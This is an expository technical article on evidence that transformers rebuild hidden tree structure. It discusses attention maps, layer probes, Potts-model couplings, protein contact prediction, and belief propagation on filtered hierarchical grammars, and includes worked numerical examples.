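# Attention Maps and Layer Probes as Evidence of Hidden Tree Structure in Transformers

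## Hidden trees, attention matrices and probes

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence of symbols, such as the words of a sentence, and computes a vector for each symbol using information from the others. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and most large language models now use some version of it. Much of the data that transformers train on has an unmarked branching structure. Words group into phrases and phrases into sentences, but the network receives the words in a row, without brackets or labels, and is trained only to predict symbols.

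Researchers have mostly used two methods to test whether a transformer rebuilds the branching structure internally. They examine its attention matrices, tables that record how heavily each position in the sequence draws on each of the others. They also train small classifiers, called probes, to recover the structure from the transformer's internal vectors.

### Trees behind strings

A linguist would divide the sentence "The dog chased a cat" into "the dog" and "chased a cat", and then divide "chased a cat" into "chased" and "a cat". The five words are the leaves of a tree. Their ancestors are symbols that nobody pronounces: a noun phrase over "the dog", another over "a cat", a verb phrase over "chased a cat", and a root over the whole sentence. A symbol's level is its distance from the root, so the root has level 0, the verb phrase level 1, "chased" level 2 and "cat" level 3. A constituent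 is the stretch of leaves that descend from one ancestor, so "chased a cat" is a constituent and "dog chased" is not.

A syntax tree describes a natural sentence but didn't generate it, and a different school of grammar might draw a different tree. With artificial data the tree is known, because the experimenter runs the generator and can record every symbol's ancestors. *How Transformers Learn Structured Data* (Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues, 2024) generates such data by drawing a root symbol at random from a small vocabulary and choosing its two children from a table $M$, in which $M_{abc}$ is the probability that symbol $a$ produces the pair $(b, c)$. Each child then produces its own pair by the same table, so there are $2^\ell$ leaves after $\ell$ rounds.

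With the vocabulary 1, 2, 3, 4 and two rounds, the root might be 2 and produce the pair 4 1. The 4 then produces 3 3, and the 1 produces 2 4. The model receives only the string 3 3 2 4. The first two leaves share an ancestor at level 1, but the second and third share only the root, even though they are neighbours. Garnier-Brun and colleagues build the table so that no pair has two possible parents. Anyone who knows the table and all the leaves can therefore work back to the root with certainty. If one leaf is missing, they can only work out probabilities, which an algorithm called belief propagation computes exactly.

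Every tree from this generator has the same shape. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, use grammars in which a symbol produces two or three others, so the shape changes from string to string. In one of their grammars an 8 can become 1 2, and a 9 can become 1 2 1. Someone reading from the left who has just met 1 2 cannot tell whether an 8 is complete or a 9 is under way, and settling the matter may take a good deal of the remaining string, which can run to hundreds of symbols. (Allen-Zhu and Li give the root level 1, so their level numbers run one higher than a count from 0.)

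### One layer, step by step

A transformer starts by looking up a vector for each symbol and adding a second vector that encodes its position. Phuong and Hutter (2022) point out in *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* that without the position vector, the network would treat the sequence as an unordered bag. A stack of layers then rewrites these vectors in turn. The hidden state $x_i$ is the vector for position $i$ after a given layer.

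Each layer begins with attention. Three learned matrices turn every hidden state into a query, a key and a value:

$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_i = W_K x_i, \qquad v_i = W_V x_i$$

The dot product of the query at position $i$ with the key at position $j$ gives a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights:

$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right) = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}$$

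Here $d$ is the number of entries in the query vector. The attention matrix is the table of all the $A_{ij}$, and each of its rows adds up to 1. Dot products of vectors with many entries tend to be large, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores push the softmax into a range where learning nearly stops. They divided by $\sqrt{d}$ to keep the scores smaller.

Position $i$ then receives the weighted sum of the values, $\sum_j A_{ij} v_j$. A residual connection adds this sum to the old $x_i$, so the old content stays available. The feed-forward network then multiplies the resulting vector by a matrix, sets negative entries to zero and multiplies by a second matrix. Another residual connection adds the result to the vector. (A rescaling step accompanies each addition and does not matter for what follows.) The feed-forward network processes each position separately, using the same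 weights for all of them.

A three-token example shows what each part does. Let the input be "dogs", "often" and a blank, and let each hidden state have three numbers. The first is 1 for a plural and −1 for a singular, the second is 1 for a noun, and the third is 1 for a blank. So "dogs" is (1, 1, 0), "often" is (0, 0, 0) and the blank is (0, 0, 1). Suppose training has set the queries and keys so that a blank scores 2.1 against a noun and 0 against anything else, after scaling. The blank's weights on the three positions are then about 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Suppose also that $W_V$ copies only the first number. The weighted sum is then (0.8, 0, 0), and adding it to the blank's hidden state gives the new hidden state (0.8, 0, 1).

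If "dog" replaced "dogs", the weights would be the same and the new state would be (−0.8, 0, 1). The feed-forward network at the third position can turn the difference between the two states into a preference for "bark" or "barks". Only attention moves information between positions, so without it the network would receive (0, 0, 1) in both cases and would give the same output for both, however it was trained.

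A layer usually runs several of these computations, called attention heads, in parallel, each with its own $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and attention matrix. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes a language model whose smaller version has 12 layers of 12 heads, and so produces 144 attention matrices for every input. The models of Garnier-Brun and colleagues have four layers with one head each, and so produce only four. Someone looking for a tree in 144 matrices has many more chances to find something that looks like one.

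Researchers have looked for such structure in these pictures, called attention maps, from the start. Vaswani and colleagues reported that many heads in their translation model seemed to behave in ways related to the syntax of the sentence. An attention map is often an average over many inputs, and Garnier-Brun and colleagues used 10,000. Averaging is reasonable when every string has a tree of the same shape, because the constituents always occupy the same positions, but it blurs them when the shapes vary.

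From the second layer on, the hidden state at position $j$ already contains information from other positions, so a large $A_{ij}$ in these layers does not mean that position $i$ is receiving information from leaf $j$ in particular.

### Two training tasks

Masked-token prediction replaces some symbols with a special marker during training, and the model must assign probabilities to the possible original symbols. Devlin and colleagues select 15% of the positions for prediction. Of these, they replace 80% with the marker and 10% with a random word, and leave 10% unchanged. Garnier-Brun and colleagues hide a single leaf at a time. Each position can use information from every other position, on both sides.

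The symbol must be hidden because the model would otherwise learn to copy it. If the symbol at position 5 stayed in the input, the first layer could copy it to position 4 and the second layer could copy it back to position 5.

Next-token prediction, the training task of the GPT models, factors the probability of a sequence into steps:

$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) = P(x_1)\,P(x_2 \mid x_1) \cdots P(x_n \mid x_1, \dots, x_{n-1})$$

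The model uses the hidden state at position $t$ to predict symbol $t+1$, so that state must not contain information from later positions. To prevent this, the architecture sets the attention score to minus infinity wherever $j > i$, which makes $A_{ij}$ zero. The half of the attention matrix above the diagonal is therefore zero whatever the model has learned. Researchers also call this restriction a mask, but Phuong and Hutter distinguish it from the mask symbol that appears in the input.

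The difference between the tasks matters for hidden trees because it determines which words a hidden state can reflect. In a masked-token model, the hidden state at "chased" can reflect the whole phrase "chased a cat", while in a next-token model it can reflect only the words up to "chased". If a probe can't recover the ancestors of such a position in a next-token model, the reason may be that the preceding text doesn't determine them.

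### Probes

A probe tests whether a hidden state contains some property that the model never had to output. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes the method formally. A trained model $f$ has hidden states $f_l(x)$ at layer $l$ on input $x$. The researcher freezes the model's weights and uses a set of inputs with labels $z$ for the property to train a classifier $g$ that predicts $z$ from $f_l(x)$. The researcher then measures $g$'s accuracy on held-out inputs.

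For the string 3 3 2 4, the labels would be 4, 4, 1, 1 at level 1 and 2, 2, 2, 2 at level 0. The probe predicts the ancestor from the hidden state of one position.

A linear probe computes $\mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$ from a hidden state $h$, so it can do little more than take weighted sums of the entries of $h$. A nonlinear probe adds at least one intermediate layer; Garnier-Brun and colleagues use one with 64 units. The more a probe can compute, the greater the risk that it computes the answer from other information in the hidden state instead of reading out an answer that is already there.

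Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, proposed putting a separate probe on every layer. In one of their image classifiers, ResNet-50, the probes' error fell from 99% at the input to 31% after the last block, with almost no reversals. Processing cannot add information about the picture, so they explain the drop by suggesting that the layers make the same information easier for a simple classifier to use. They also found that probes on an untrained network for reading handwritten digits got the error down from 8% to 2%, which is one reason a probe's score means little without a baseline.

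Probing a transformer layer by layer works the same way, with one probe for each pair of layer and ancestor level, so four layers and four levels require sixteen probes. The rule that processing adds no information applies to the whole row of hidden states, but a probe usually receives only one of them. The state at a single position can gain information from layer to layer because attention brings it in from other positions. If level-1 ancestors become readable only in a later layer than level-3 ancestors, the reason may be that the model has by then gathered information from a longer stretch of leaves into one position.

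### Four claims

Experiments of these kinds bear on four different claims, and reports of them easily slide from one to another:

- The model predicts well.
- Its attention pattern matches the tree.
- Its hidden states contain the tree.
- Its predictions depend on that content.

None of these implies the next. (Predicting well, incidentally, means coming close to the best attainable score. When the branching is random, nobody can guess every missing leaf.)

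Allen-Zhu and Li deliberately built a variant of GPT-2 that could predict well without a tree in its attention matrices. Its attention weights are constants that average uniformly over earlier symbols, in windows of various lengths. Because these matrices are the same for every string, they cannot follow any one string's tree. The variant still learned the grammars, and on the hardest of them its divergence from the true distribution was 0.0011, compared with 0.0046 for the ordinary model. Garnier-Brun and colleagues found a milder case in models trained to name the root. The models reached the best possible accuracy, and their attention maps showed blocks of roughly constituent size, but it was hard to tell which layer did what.

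A tree-shaped attention pattern also doesn't guarantee that the tree is in the hidden states. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, stress that which positions a head reads from is separable from what it moves. In the example with the blank, $W_Q$ and $W_K$ produced the weight of 0.8 on "dogs", while $W_V$ let the plural marking travel. If $W_V$ were set to zero, that layer's attention matrix would stay exactly the same, but the head would carry nothing. If all the trees have the same shape, position vectors alone could also produce a map with neat blocks, whatever the symbols are.

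Finding information about a property in a model's representations also doesn't show that the model uses it, because researchers train the probe separately from the model and nothing ties the model's output to what the probe found. Belinkov reviews a test in which the property had the same value throughout the model's training data, so it could not have helped the model with its task. Probes could still learn to predict the property.

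Showing that a model uses a piece of information requires an intervention, which means changing a hidden state or an attention pattern and then checking the predictions. Belinkov's review describes two such experiments with different results. Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe to adjust a language model's hidden states, and the model became better at matching verbs to their subjects in number. Elazar and colleagues erased properties such as part of speech and found that a high probe score for a property did not reliably mean a large drop in performance when it was removed. A similar test for a hidden tree would alter the hidden states for the leaves 3 3 2 4 until a probe decoded a different ancestor for the last two. If the model uses that ancestor, its predictions for those two leaves should shift towards the pairs that the new ancestor tends to produce.

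## One attention layer trained on data with known pairwise couplings

An attention matrix is a table of weights between pairs of positions, so it is easiest to check on data whose only structure is another such table. Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2023) generated data of this kind in *Mapping of attention mechanisms to a generalized Potts model*. Certain positions in the data influence each other directly, with no tree or hidden symbols. Because they chose which positions did so, they could compare the trained layer's attention matrix with the true table.

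### The generalized Potts model

The Potts model comes from statistical physics, where it describes sites that can each be in one of several states. For sequences, a site is a position and a state is a symbol. In the standard model only identical symbols interact. Rende and colleagues let any two symbols interact, since words and amino acids resemble each other to varying degrees. The probability of a sequence of length $L$ is then

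$$P(s_1, \dots, s_L) \propto \exp\Big(\beta \sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\, U_{s_i s_j}\Big)$$

The matrix $J$ gives the coupling between each pair of positions, and $U$ gives the affinity between each pair of symbols. If $J_{37} = 1$ and $U_{ab}$ is large, an $a$ at position 3 makes a $b$ at position 7 more likely. If $J_{37} = 0$, the two positions have no direct influence on each other. The number $\beta$ sets the overall strength of the couplings.

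Masked-token prediction requires the probability of one symbol given all the others, which for this model is

$$P(s_i = a \mid \text{the rest}) \propto \exp\Big(\beta \sum_{j \neq i} J_{ij}\, U_{a s_j}\Big)$$

The sum has the same form as the weighted sum of values in an attention layer, with $J_{ij}$ in place of the attention weight.

Rende and colleagues used 20 positions and 20 symbols, a $J$ made of zeros and ones, and a $U$ of random Gaussian numbers. They drew the sequences by Gibbs sampling, a Monte Carlo method that starts from a random sequence and redraws one symbol at a time from the formula above. They kept 3,000 sequences, with 10,000 passes between one and the next so that they would be close to independent. They tuned $\beta$ so that sequences differed from each other at 30% of positions on average, which is typical of a family of related proteins.

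### Standard and factored attention

A standard transformer with one layer and one head did not reach the lowest possible loss on this data, and its attention matrix only partly matched $J$. A three-layer transformer predicted better, but it has three attention matrices with nonlinear steps between them, and Rende and colleagues found no straightforward way to combine them into one map.

The single layer has trouble because it adds the symbol and position vectors before it computes anything. The score between a masked position $i$ and another position $j$ therefore depends partly on the symbol at $j$, and the value from $j$ depends partly on the position $j$ itself. In the data, $J_{ij}$ is the same whatever the symbols are, so training has to cancel these extra terms. The vectors in this experiment also had only 20 entries, too few to give 20 symbols and 20 positions separate directions,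 so a wider standard layer might have come closer.

Factored attention removes the extra terms by design. Bhattacharya, Thomas and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Potts and Transformer Protein Models Through the Lens of Simplified Attention*, had introduced it for proteins. The attention weights depend only on positions and the values only on symbols, so the output at the masked position is

$$h_i = \sum_j A_{ij} V s_j$$

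where $s_j$ is now a vector with a 1 for the symbol at $j$ and 0 elsewhere. If $A = \beta J$ and $V = U$, the softmax of $h_i$ is exactly the Potts formula for the missing symbol. (Each row of $A$ must add up to 1, while a row of $J$ can hold any number of ones. The masked position can absorb the difference, because its own vector is zero and any weight on it adds nothing.)

The factored layer reached the lowest possible loss, and its attention matrix reproduced $J$. Rende and colleagues proved that its training loss is identical to that of pseudo-likelihood, an older statistical method that fits each symbol's probability given all the others. Pseudo-likelihood estimates converge to the true parameters as the number of samples grows, so the factored layer's estimates do too. The loss rose as the researchers reintroduced more mixing of symbols and positions.

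The results are less reliable with little data. In a simplified version with Gaussian variables, the error on new sequences rose with the number of samples, peaked when that number equalled the sequence length, and then fell.

The exact match also requires the data to have only pairwise interactions. Rende and colleagues expect interactions among three or more positions to require additional layers. Leaves of a hidden tree will generally have such interactions, because several leaves can depend on one ancestor in a way that pairwise couplings cannot reproduce.

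### Attention by position and by content

A factored layer uses the same weights for every sequence. A standard layer can use weights that depend on the symbols, and Cui, Behrens and colleagues (2024), in *A Phase Transition between Positional and Semantic Learning in a Solvable Model*, worked out when it should. Their inputs are "sentences" of random Gaussian vectors, and the layer has to reproduce the output of a target layer with the attention matrix

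$$T(x) = (1-\omega)\,\mathrm{softmax}\left(\tfrac{1}{d}\, x\, Q_* Q_*^{\top} x^{\top}\right) + \omega A$$

The first term depends on the content $x$ of the tokens. The second is a fixed table $A$ that depends only on their positions, and $\omega$ sets the balance between the two terms. Each token's vector has $d$ entries, and $Q_*$ is a vector of weights that the trained layer is not given. Cui and colleagues let $d$ and the number of training sentences $n$ grow together and solved for the lowest minimum of the training loss as a function of the ratio $n/d$.

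The layer's weights at the lowest minimum align with the position vectors below a critical ratio and with $Q_*$ above it, in each case with no overlap with the other. The switch is abrupt and generally requires more data when $\omega$ is larger. Simulations with two-token sentences and $d = 1{,}000$ agreed well with the theory.

Cui and colleagues compared the attention layer with a simpler layer that uses one trainable table of weights for all inputs. In the setting they plotted, the simpler layer had the smaller error as long as attention relied on position. Attention did better only after it switched to relying on content, and in some cases only with still more data. The best possible table is the target's attention matrix averaged over inputs. An attention map averaged over many inputs is also a single table, so the average alone cannot show whether the weights vary with content.

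The theory locates minima but doesn't predict which one training will find. In the main simulations, Cui and colleagues started gradient descent near the minimum they wanted to reach. For the content-based minimum, they started from the target's own weights. From random starting points, training could end in either minimum or get stuck elsewhere. The model is also much simpler than a language model. It has one head, tied queries and keys, and no trainable values, and its input tokens are statistically independent of one another. Still, it shows that two layers trained on the same task can have different kinds of attention matrices, depending on the amount of data and the starting point.

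### Correlation and coupling

The Potts experiment compared attention with couplings, which are different from correlations. Take three spins in a row, each either $+1$ or $-1$, with a coupling of 1 between neighbours and none between the two ends:

$$P(s_1, s_2, s_3) \propto \exp(s_1 s_2 + s_2 s_3)$$

Neighbouring spins have a correlation of $\tanh 1 \approx 0.76$. The ends have a correlation of $\tanh^2 1 \approx 0.58$, although they interact only through the middle spin. Someone who knows only $s_3$ can guess $s_1$ correctly 79% of the time. Someone who knows only $s_2$ will be right 88% of the time, and learning $s_3$ as well doesn't help, because

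$$P(s_1 = +1 \mid s_2, s_3) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2 s_2}}$$

does not contain $s_3$. A factored layer trained to predict $s_1$ would therefore end up with almost no weight on $s_3$, despite the correlation of 0.58. A missing link in an attention map does not mean that two positions are unrelated.

If the middle spin $s_2$ is hidden, as an ancestor in a tree would be, $s_3$ is the only evidence about $s_1$, and the layer needs a weight between them. Summing over the two values of $s_2$ gives $s_1$ and $s_3$ exactly the same distribution as two spins with a direct coupling of about 0.66. With data from these two leaves alone, a hidden ancestor could not be distinguished from a direct link using any attention map.

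Protein researchers met the problem of indirect correlation before transformers existed. They line up related proteins in a table called an alignment, with one protein per row and matching positions in the same column, and look for columns that vary together. *From principal component to direct coupling analysis of coevolution in proteins* (2012) explains that a network of direct couplings can generate all the observed covariances, including those between uncoupled positions. Direct coupling analysis fits a Potts model to recover this network. In *Direct-coupling analysis of residue co-evolution captures native contacts across many protein families* (2011), Morcos, Pagnani and colleagues ranked pairs of columns by "direct information", the part of their mutual information that comes from the direct coupling alone.

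### Attention maps and protein contacts

A protein is a chain of amino acids, also called residues, which come in 20 kinds. When the chain folds, residues far apart along it can end up touching. Researchers usually count two residues as in contact if they lie within 8 ångströms of each other. A mutation at one residue in such a pair often requires a compensating mutation at the other, so contacts leave couplings in the alignment. Protein structures measured in the laboratory show where the contacts are, so researchers can check an attention map against them.

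*Direct coupling analysis and the attention mechanism* (Caredda and Pagnani, 2025) is the closest counterpart to the Potts experiment. Caredda and Pagnani trained single layers of factored attention with several heads on real protein families, then summed the heads' attention matrices to score each pair of positions. These scores predicted contacts about as accurately as the usual coupling score, which also uses the value matrices. Different random starts gave somewhat different results, so they merged about 20 runs per family.

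Large protein language models are deeper and use standard attention. *BERTology Meets Biology* (Vig et al., 2020) examined five of them and found that the best-matching head in each put between 44.5% and 63.2% of its attention on contacts, which made up only 1.3% of all pairs. *Predicting RNA Structure Utilizing Attention from Pretrained Language Models* (2025), which used newer models and 15,008 proteins, reports 95.8% for a head in ESM-2, a widely used protein model. These figures are for the best heads out of hundreds.

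Rao and colleagues replaced the choice of a single head with a probe in 2021. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), which reuses their method, gives the probability of a contact between residues $i$ and $j$ as

$$p(c_{ij}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-\beta_0 - \sum_{l,k} \beta_{kl}\, a_{ij}^{kl}\right)}$$

Here $a_{ij}^{kl}$ is the attention between $i$ and $j$ in head $k$ of layer $l$, averaged over both directions and corrected for positions that attract attention from across the sequence. In the 2026 work, twenty proteins with known structures were enough to fit the weights. Thorstenson (2026) notes in *Protein contacts are already in the attention* that Rao and colleagues' probe gave weight to only about 102 of 660 heads, and that averaging the ten best heads did better than the fitted formula.

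None of this shows that the model's predictions depend on the contacts. In *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs*, Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues (2024) tested the predictions more directly by replacing each residue in turn with every other amino acid and recording how the model's predictions changed at all the other positions. For each protein, they took the strongest long-range pairs, half as many as the protein has residues. Across 1,431 proteins, an average of 80% of these pairs were real contacts, compared with 67% for a linear coupling model fitted to alignments.

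Zhang and colleagues then hid most of each sequence and checked which contacts the model could still predict. Revealing residues next to the two contacting segments restored contacts roughly three times as effectively as revealing the same number at random. They concluded that ESM-2 stores couplings between pairs of short sequence patterns and looks them up. A model that had learned the physics of folding should also have treated shortened proteins differently from full ones. For 18 shortened proteins, the structure predictor built on ESM-2 generally gave the same fold as in the full protein, often with water-repelling surfaces left exposed.

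Two preprints from 2026 limit the evidence further. Thorstenson averaged a few attention heads, chosen using ten labelled proteins, and predicted contacts better than Zhang and colleagues' substitution method. But on 29 proteins published after the models' training data and filtered for similarity to known sequences, precision fell by 30 to 36 percentage points for both methods. The drop may be partly because these proteins were harder and partly because earlier tests used proteins too similar to the training data. Neither method recovered the contact signal in the two next-token models Thorstenson tried, though those models also differed from the others in ways besides their training task.

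*Protein Language Models Fail To Capture Contact Predictions Under Invariant Relabeling* (Batra and Keluskar, 2026) applies the same random swap of amino acid letters to every sequence. This leaves all relationships between columns intact, and a Potts model fitted to the relabeled alignment predicts the same contacts as before. ESM-2 kept only 1.5% of its predicted contacts on average across nine proteins. When the swaps stayed within groups of chemically similar amino acids, it kept 65.5%.

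The unfamiliarity of the renamed proteins, as measured by the probability the model assigned to their sequences, doesn't explain the whole loss in contact prediction. Batra and Keluskar found that this probability stopped falling once they had swapped six letters, but the contact predictions kept getting worse as they swapped more.

However, their result does not show that ESM-2 lacks couplings. The Potts model is refitted after the renaming, while ESM-2 keeps the weights it learned from the original letters. A factored layer with a fixed $U$ would also mispredict the renamed sequences, even though its attention matrix would stay the same. The test is evidence against ESM-2 inferring couplings from column statistics regardless of the letters used, but it is compatible with ESM-2 storing couplings between particular residues.

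### Attention across related sequences

Related proteins descend from a common ancestor, so an alignment of them has its own hidden tree, whose leaves are whole sequences. MSA Transformer, a protein model that takes an entire alignment as input, has attention along each row and down each column, between sequences. In *Protein language models trained on multiple sequence alignments learn phylogenetic relationships*, Lupo, Sgarbossa and Bitbol (2022) asked whether the column attention reflects how closely the sequences are related.

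They measured relatedness by Hamming distance, the share of positions at which two sequences differ. For each of 15 protein families, they used 70% of the sequences to fit a logistic formula that predicts this distance from the model's 144 column-attention maps, averaged over columns. The formula explained more than 84% of the variance in distance among the remaining sequences in every family. A single formula fitted on 12 families explained a median of 60% of the variance across all 15. The same procedure did far worse on a randomly initialized network, so training accounts for most of the result.

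The tree also creates correlations unrelated to contacts between columns. Lupo and colleagues measured the effect by sampling artificial sequences from Potts models, either independently or along a tree inferred from real proteins. They tried to recover the strongest couplings and scored the result on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score of a pseudo-likelihood Potts fit fell from 0.88 on independent sequences to 0.64 on sequences sampled along the tree, while that of MSA Transformer's row attention fell only from 0.75 to 0.68.

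Lupo and colleagues conclude that the model encodes detailed evolutionary relationships, but Hamming distance is weaker evidence of a hidden tree than their conclusion suggests. It is a count of the differences between visible sequences, so column attention could track it by matching similar sequences, without representing their ancestors.

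## Masked-token training on filtered trees: predictions and attention maps

Garnier-Brun and colleagues knew every ancestor in their artificial trees, whereas the ancestors of real proteins are unrecorded. They also had an exact algorithm for the probability of any missing leaf, and they could remove the upper part of the tree from the training data. This let them check a transformer's predictions against the exact probabilities and see whether its attention maps changed when the tree did.

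### The generator and the filter

The main experiments use trees with four rounds of branching, and so 16 leaves, and a vocabulary of $q = 4$ symbols. Four symbols can form 16 ordered pairs. The table $M$ assigns four of these pairs to each symbol as its possible children, and no two symbols share a pair. Within each set of four, the probabilities are random:

$$M_{abc} = \frac{e^{\sigma \xi_{abc}}}{\sum_{(b',c') \in O_a} e^{\sigma \xi_{ab'c'}}}$$

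Here $O_a$ is the set of pairs assigned to $a$, each $\xi$ is drawn from a standard Gaussian, and $\sigma = 1$. Each symbol therefore has some common pairs and some rare ones. All the main experiments use the same randomly drawn table.

The four sets cover all 16 pairs, so each of the $4^{16}$ (about 4.3 billion) strings of 16 symbols is grammatical and has exactly one tree. The grammar makes some of these strings much more likely than others.

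In the full tree, a parent produces its two children as a pair, so knowing the left child helps predict the right one even when the parent is known. Filtering at level $k$ removes this dependence from the top of the tree. The generator draws the root, then draws each of the $2^k$ symbols at level $k$ independently given the root. From level $k$ down, parents produce pairs as usual.

With $k = 0$, the tree is complete. With $k = 2$ in a 16-leaf tree, the four symbols at level 2 are drawn separately, and each produces a block of four leaves. Strong correlations remain only within blocks of $2^{\ell-k}$ leaves, where $\ell$ is the number of rounds. In the 16-leaf tree, these blocks have 8, 4, 2 and 1 leaves for $k = 1$, 2, 3 and 4.

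The separate draws keep the symbol frequencies at each position the same as in the full tree and change only the dependence between positions. Let $M^L_{ab} = \sum_c M_{abc}$ be the probability that the left child of $a$ is $b$, and define $M^R$ in the same way for the right child. For a symbol reached from the root by going left and then right, the generator uses the probabilities in the matrix product $M^L M^R$. The blocks remain somewhat correlated because they all descend from one root.

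### Belief propagation on a small tree

Belief propagation works by sending messages along the branches of the tree. A message is a list of $q$ numbers, one for each value that a hidden symbol could have. The upward message from a symbol sums up the evidence from the leaves below it. If a parent $u$ has children $l$ and $r$, its upward message combines theirs:

$$\nu_u(a) \propto \sum_{b,c} M_{abc}\, \nu_l(b)\, \nu_r(c)$$

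A known leaf sends a 1 for its own symbol and 0 for the rest, while a masked leaf sends equal numbers for all symbols. The downward message to a symbol sums up the evidence from everywhere else in the tree. For the right child it is

$$\hat\nu_r(c) \propto \sum_{a,b} \hat\nu_u(a)\, M_{abc}\, \nu_l(b)$$

and the formula for the left child is its mirror image. The downward pass starts at the root with the root's own probabilities. After one pass up and one pass down, the message that reaches the masked leaf gives the exact probability of each symbol there. The cost grows only in proportion to the size of the tree.

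A grammar with two symbols is small enough to work through by hand. The root is A or B with equal probability. An A produces AA with probability 0.9 or BB with probability 0.1, and a B produces AB with probability 0.6 or BA with probability 0.4. The tree has four leaves. The third is A and the fourth is masked, and the task is to find the probability that the fourth is A.

The first two leaves have parent $u$, and the last two have parent $v$. Since the third leaf is A, either $v$ is A and produced AA, or $v$ is B and produced AB, so the masked leaf is A exactly when $v$ is A. The upward message to $v$ is therefore proportional to 0.9 for A and 0.6 for B.

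Suppose first that a model ignores the first pair of leaves. Before any evidence, $v$ is A with probability $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.65$. The probability that the masked leaf is A is then

$$\frac{0.65 \times 0.9}{0.65 \times 0.9 + 0.35 \times 0.6} = \frac{0.585}{0.795} \approx 0.74$$

Now suppose the first pair is AA. Only an A can produce AA, so $u$ must be A. Either the root was A and produced AA, with probability $0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.45$, or it was B and produced AB, with probability $0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.30$. The downward message to $v$ is 0.45 to 0.30, or 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, and the answer becomes

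$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.9}{0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.6} = \frac{0.54}{0.78} \approx 0.69$$

If the first pair is AB instead, $u$ must be B. The root was either A and produced BB (0.05) or B and produced BA (0.20), so the downward message is 0.2 for B and 0.8 for A:

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.9}{0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.6} = \frac{0.72}{0.84} \approx 0.86$$

Filtering this grammar at level 1 changes the masked leaf's probabilities because the generator now draws $u$ and $v$ separately. If the root is A, each of them is A with probability 0.9. If the root is B, $u$ is A with probability 0.6 and $v$ with probability 0.4. When the first pair is AA, the weight for $v$ being A is $0.5 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.525$ and the weight for $v$ being B is 0.225, so the masked leaf is A with probability 0.78. When the first pair is AB, the same steps give 0.60.

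| First pair | Full tree | Filtered at level 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| AA | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| AB | 0.86 | 0.60 |

An AA in the first pair lowers the probability in the full tree and raises it in the filtered one, so a model's probabilities can show which of the two trees it has learned. Accuracy doesn't distinguish the trees in this example, because A is the best guess in every row.

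### Predictions compared with exact probabilities

Garnier-Brun and colleagues trained their four-layer, single-head transformers, which have 128-dimensional hidden states, to predict one masked leaf at a time. The main training set has $2^{18}$ (262,144) sequences, at most 0.006% of the possible strings. Reaching the best attainable accuracy took about 1,000 passes through the data, compared with about ten for models trained to predict the root.

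The researchers then compared all four output probabilities with those from belief propagation. On 10,000 sequences of the kind used in training, the two matched closely. On strings of independent, uniformly random symbols, the predictions scattered more widely around the exact values but still correlated highly with them.

On familiar sequences, any sufficiently flexible model will approach the exact probabilities if its training succeeds, whatever it does internally, because the usual training loss is lowest on average when the predicted probabilities are the true ones. In the small grammar, 69% of the strings with AA in the first pair and A in third place have an A under the mask, so a prediction of 0.69 for A minimizes the average loss on them. Garnier-Brun and colleagues call the match between predicted and exact probabilities remarkable because the model receives only the correct symbol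 in training, never a probability, but the training loss makes the match less surprising.

The uniform strings are a harder test because they contain rare pairs far more often than the training data does. The training loss depended very little on how the model handled those pairs. A model that had only stored the common contexts would probably do badly on these strings.

Another test used data filtered differently from the training data. A model trained on full trees and tested on filtered ones matched the accuracy of belief propagation that wrongly assumes a full tree. In the small grammar, such a model would still predict 0.69 after AA, although the right answer for filtered trees is 0.78. Models trained to name the root behaved in the same way. Those trained on filtered trees and tested on full ones also matched the accuracy of belief propagation that assumes the filter.

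Together these results are good evidence that the transformers compute nearly the same function as belief propagation. Garnier-Brun and colleagues go further and describe a near equivalence in computation. The outputs alone can't establish this, since a different procedure with the same output probabilities would pass the same tests.

### The order of learning

Belief propagation can also assume a tree filtered at any level, which gives five sets of predictions for the same input. Garnier-Brun and colleagues compared the model's predictions with each set during training, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions agree and grows as they differ. The model's predictions were closest first to those that assume heavy filtering, then to those that assume progressively less, until they matched those for the full tree, so the model learned short-range correlations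 before long-range ones.

A second measurement was consistent with this. In a run with $2^{17}$ training sequences, accuracy on test data filtered at each of the five levels changed in clear steps. In the models trained to predict the root, accuracy on the most heavily filtered data first rose, then fell as the models began to rely on long-range correlations that this data did not contain.

Cagnetta and Wyart (2024), in *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired*, offer an explanation in terms of signal and noise. Their generator also uses a fixed tree and pairs that no two parents share, but each of its $v$ symbols has $m$ equally likely pairs. The task is to predict the last leaf. Let $h$ be the number of rounds between the last leaf and the nearest ancestor it shares with some other leaf, so that $h = 1$ for its sibling. The typical size of the correlation between the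 two leaves is about

$$C_h \approx \sqrt{\frac{1 - m/v}{v^3\, m^{2h-1}}}$$

Each additional round divides the correlation by $m$, because it adds another random choice on both branches. A learner has to estimate these correlations from a finite number $P$ of sequences. Any given pair of symbols occurs in roughly one sequence in $v^2$, and the random error in its estimated frequency is about $1/(v\sqrt{P})$. A correlation stands out only when it is larger than this error, which requires at least

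$$P_h = \frac{v\, m^{2h-1}}{1 - m/v}$$

sequences. With $v = 32$ and $m = 8$, the sibling's correlation stands out after about 340 sequences, that of the next pair after about 22,000, and that of the next four leaves after about 1.4 million.

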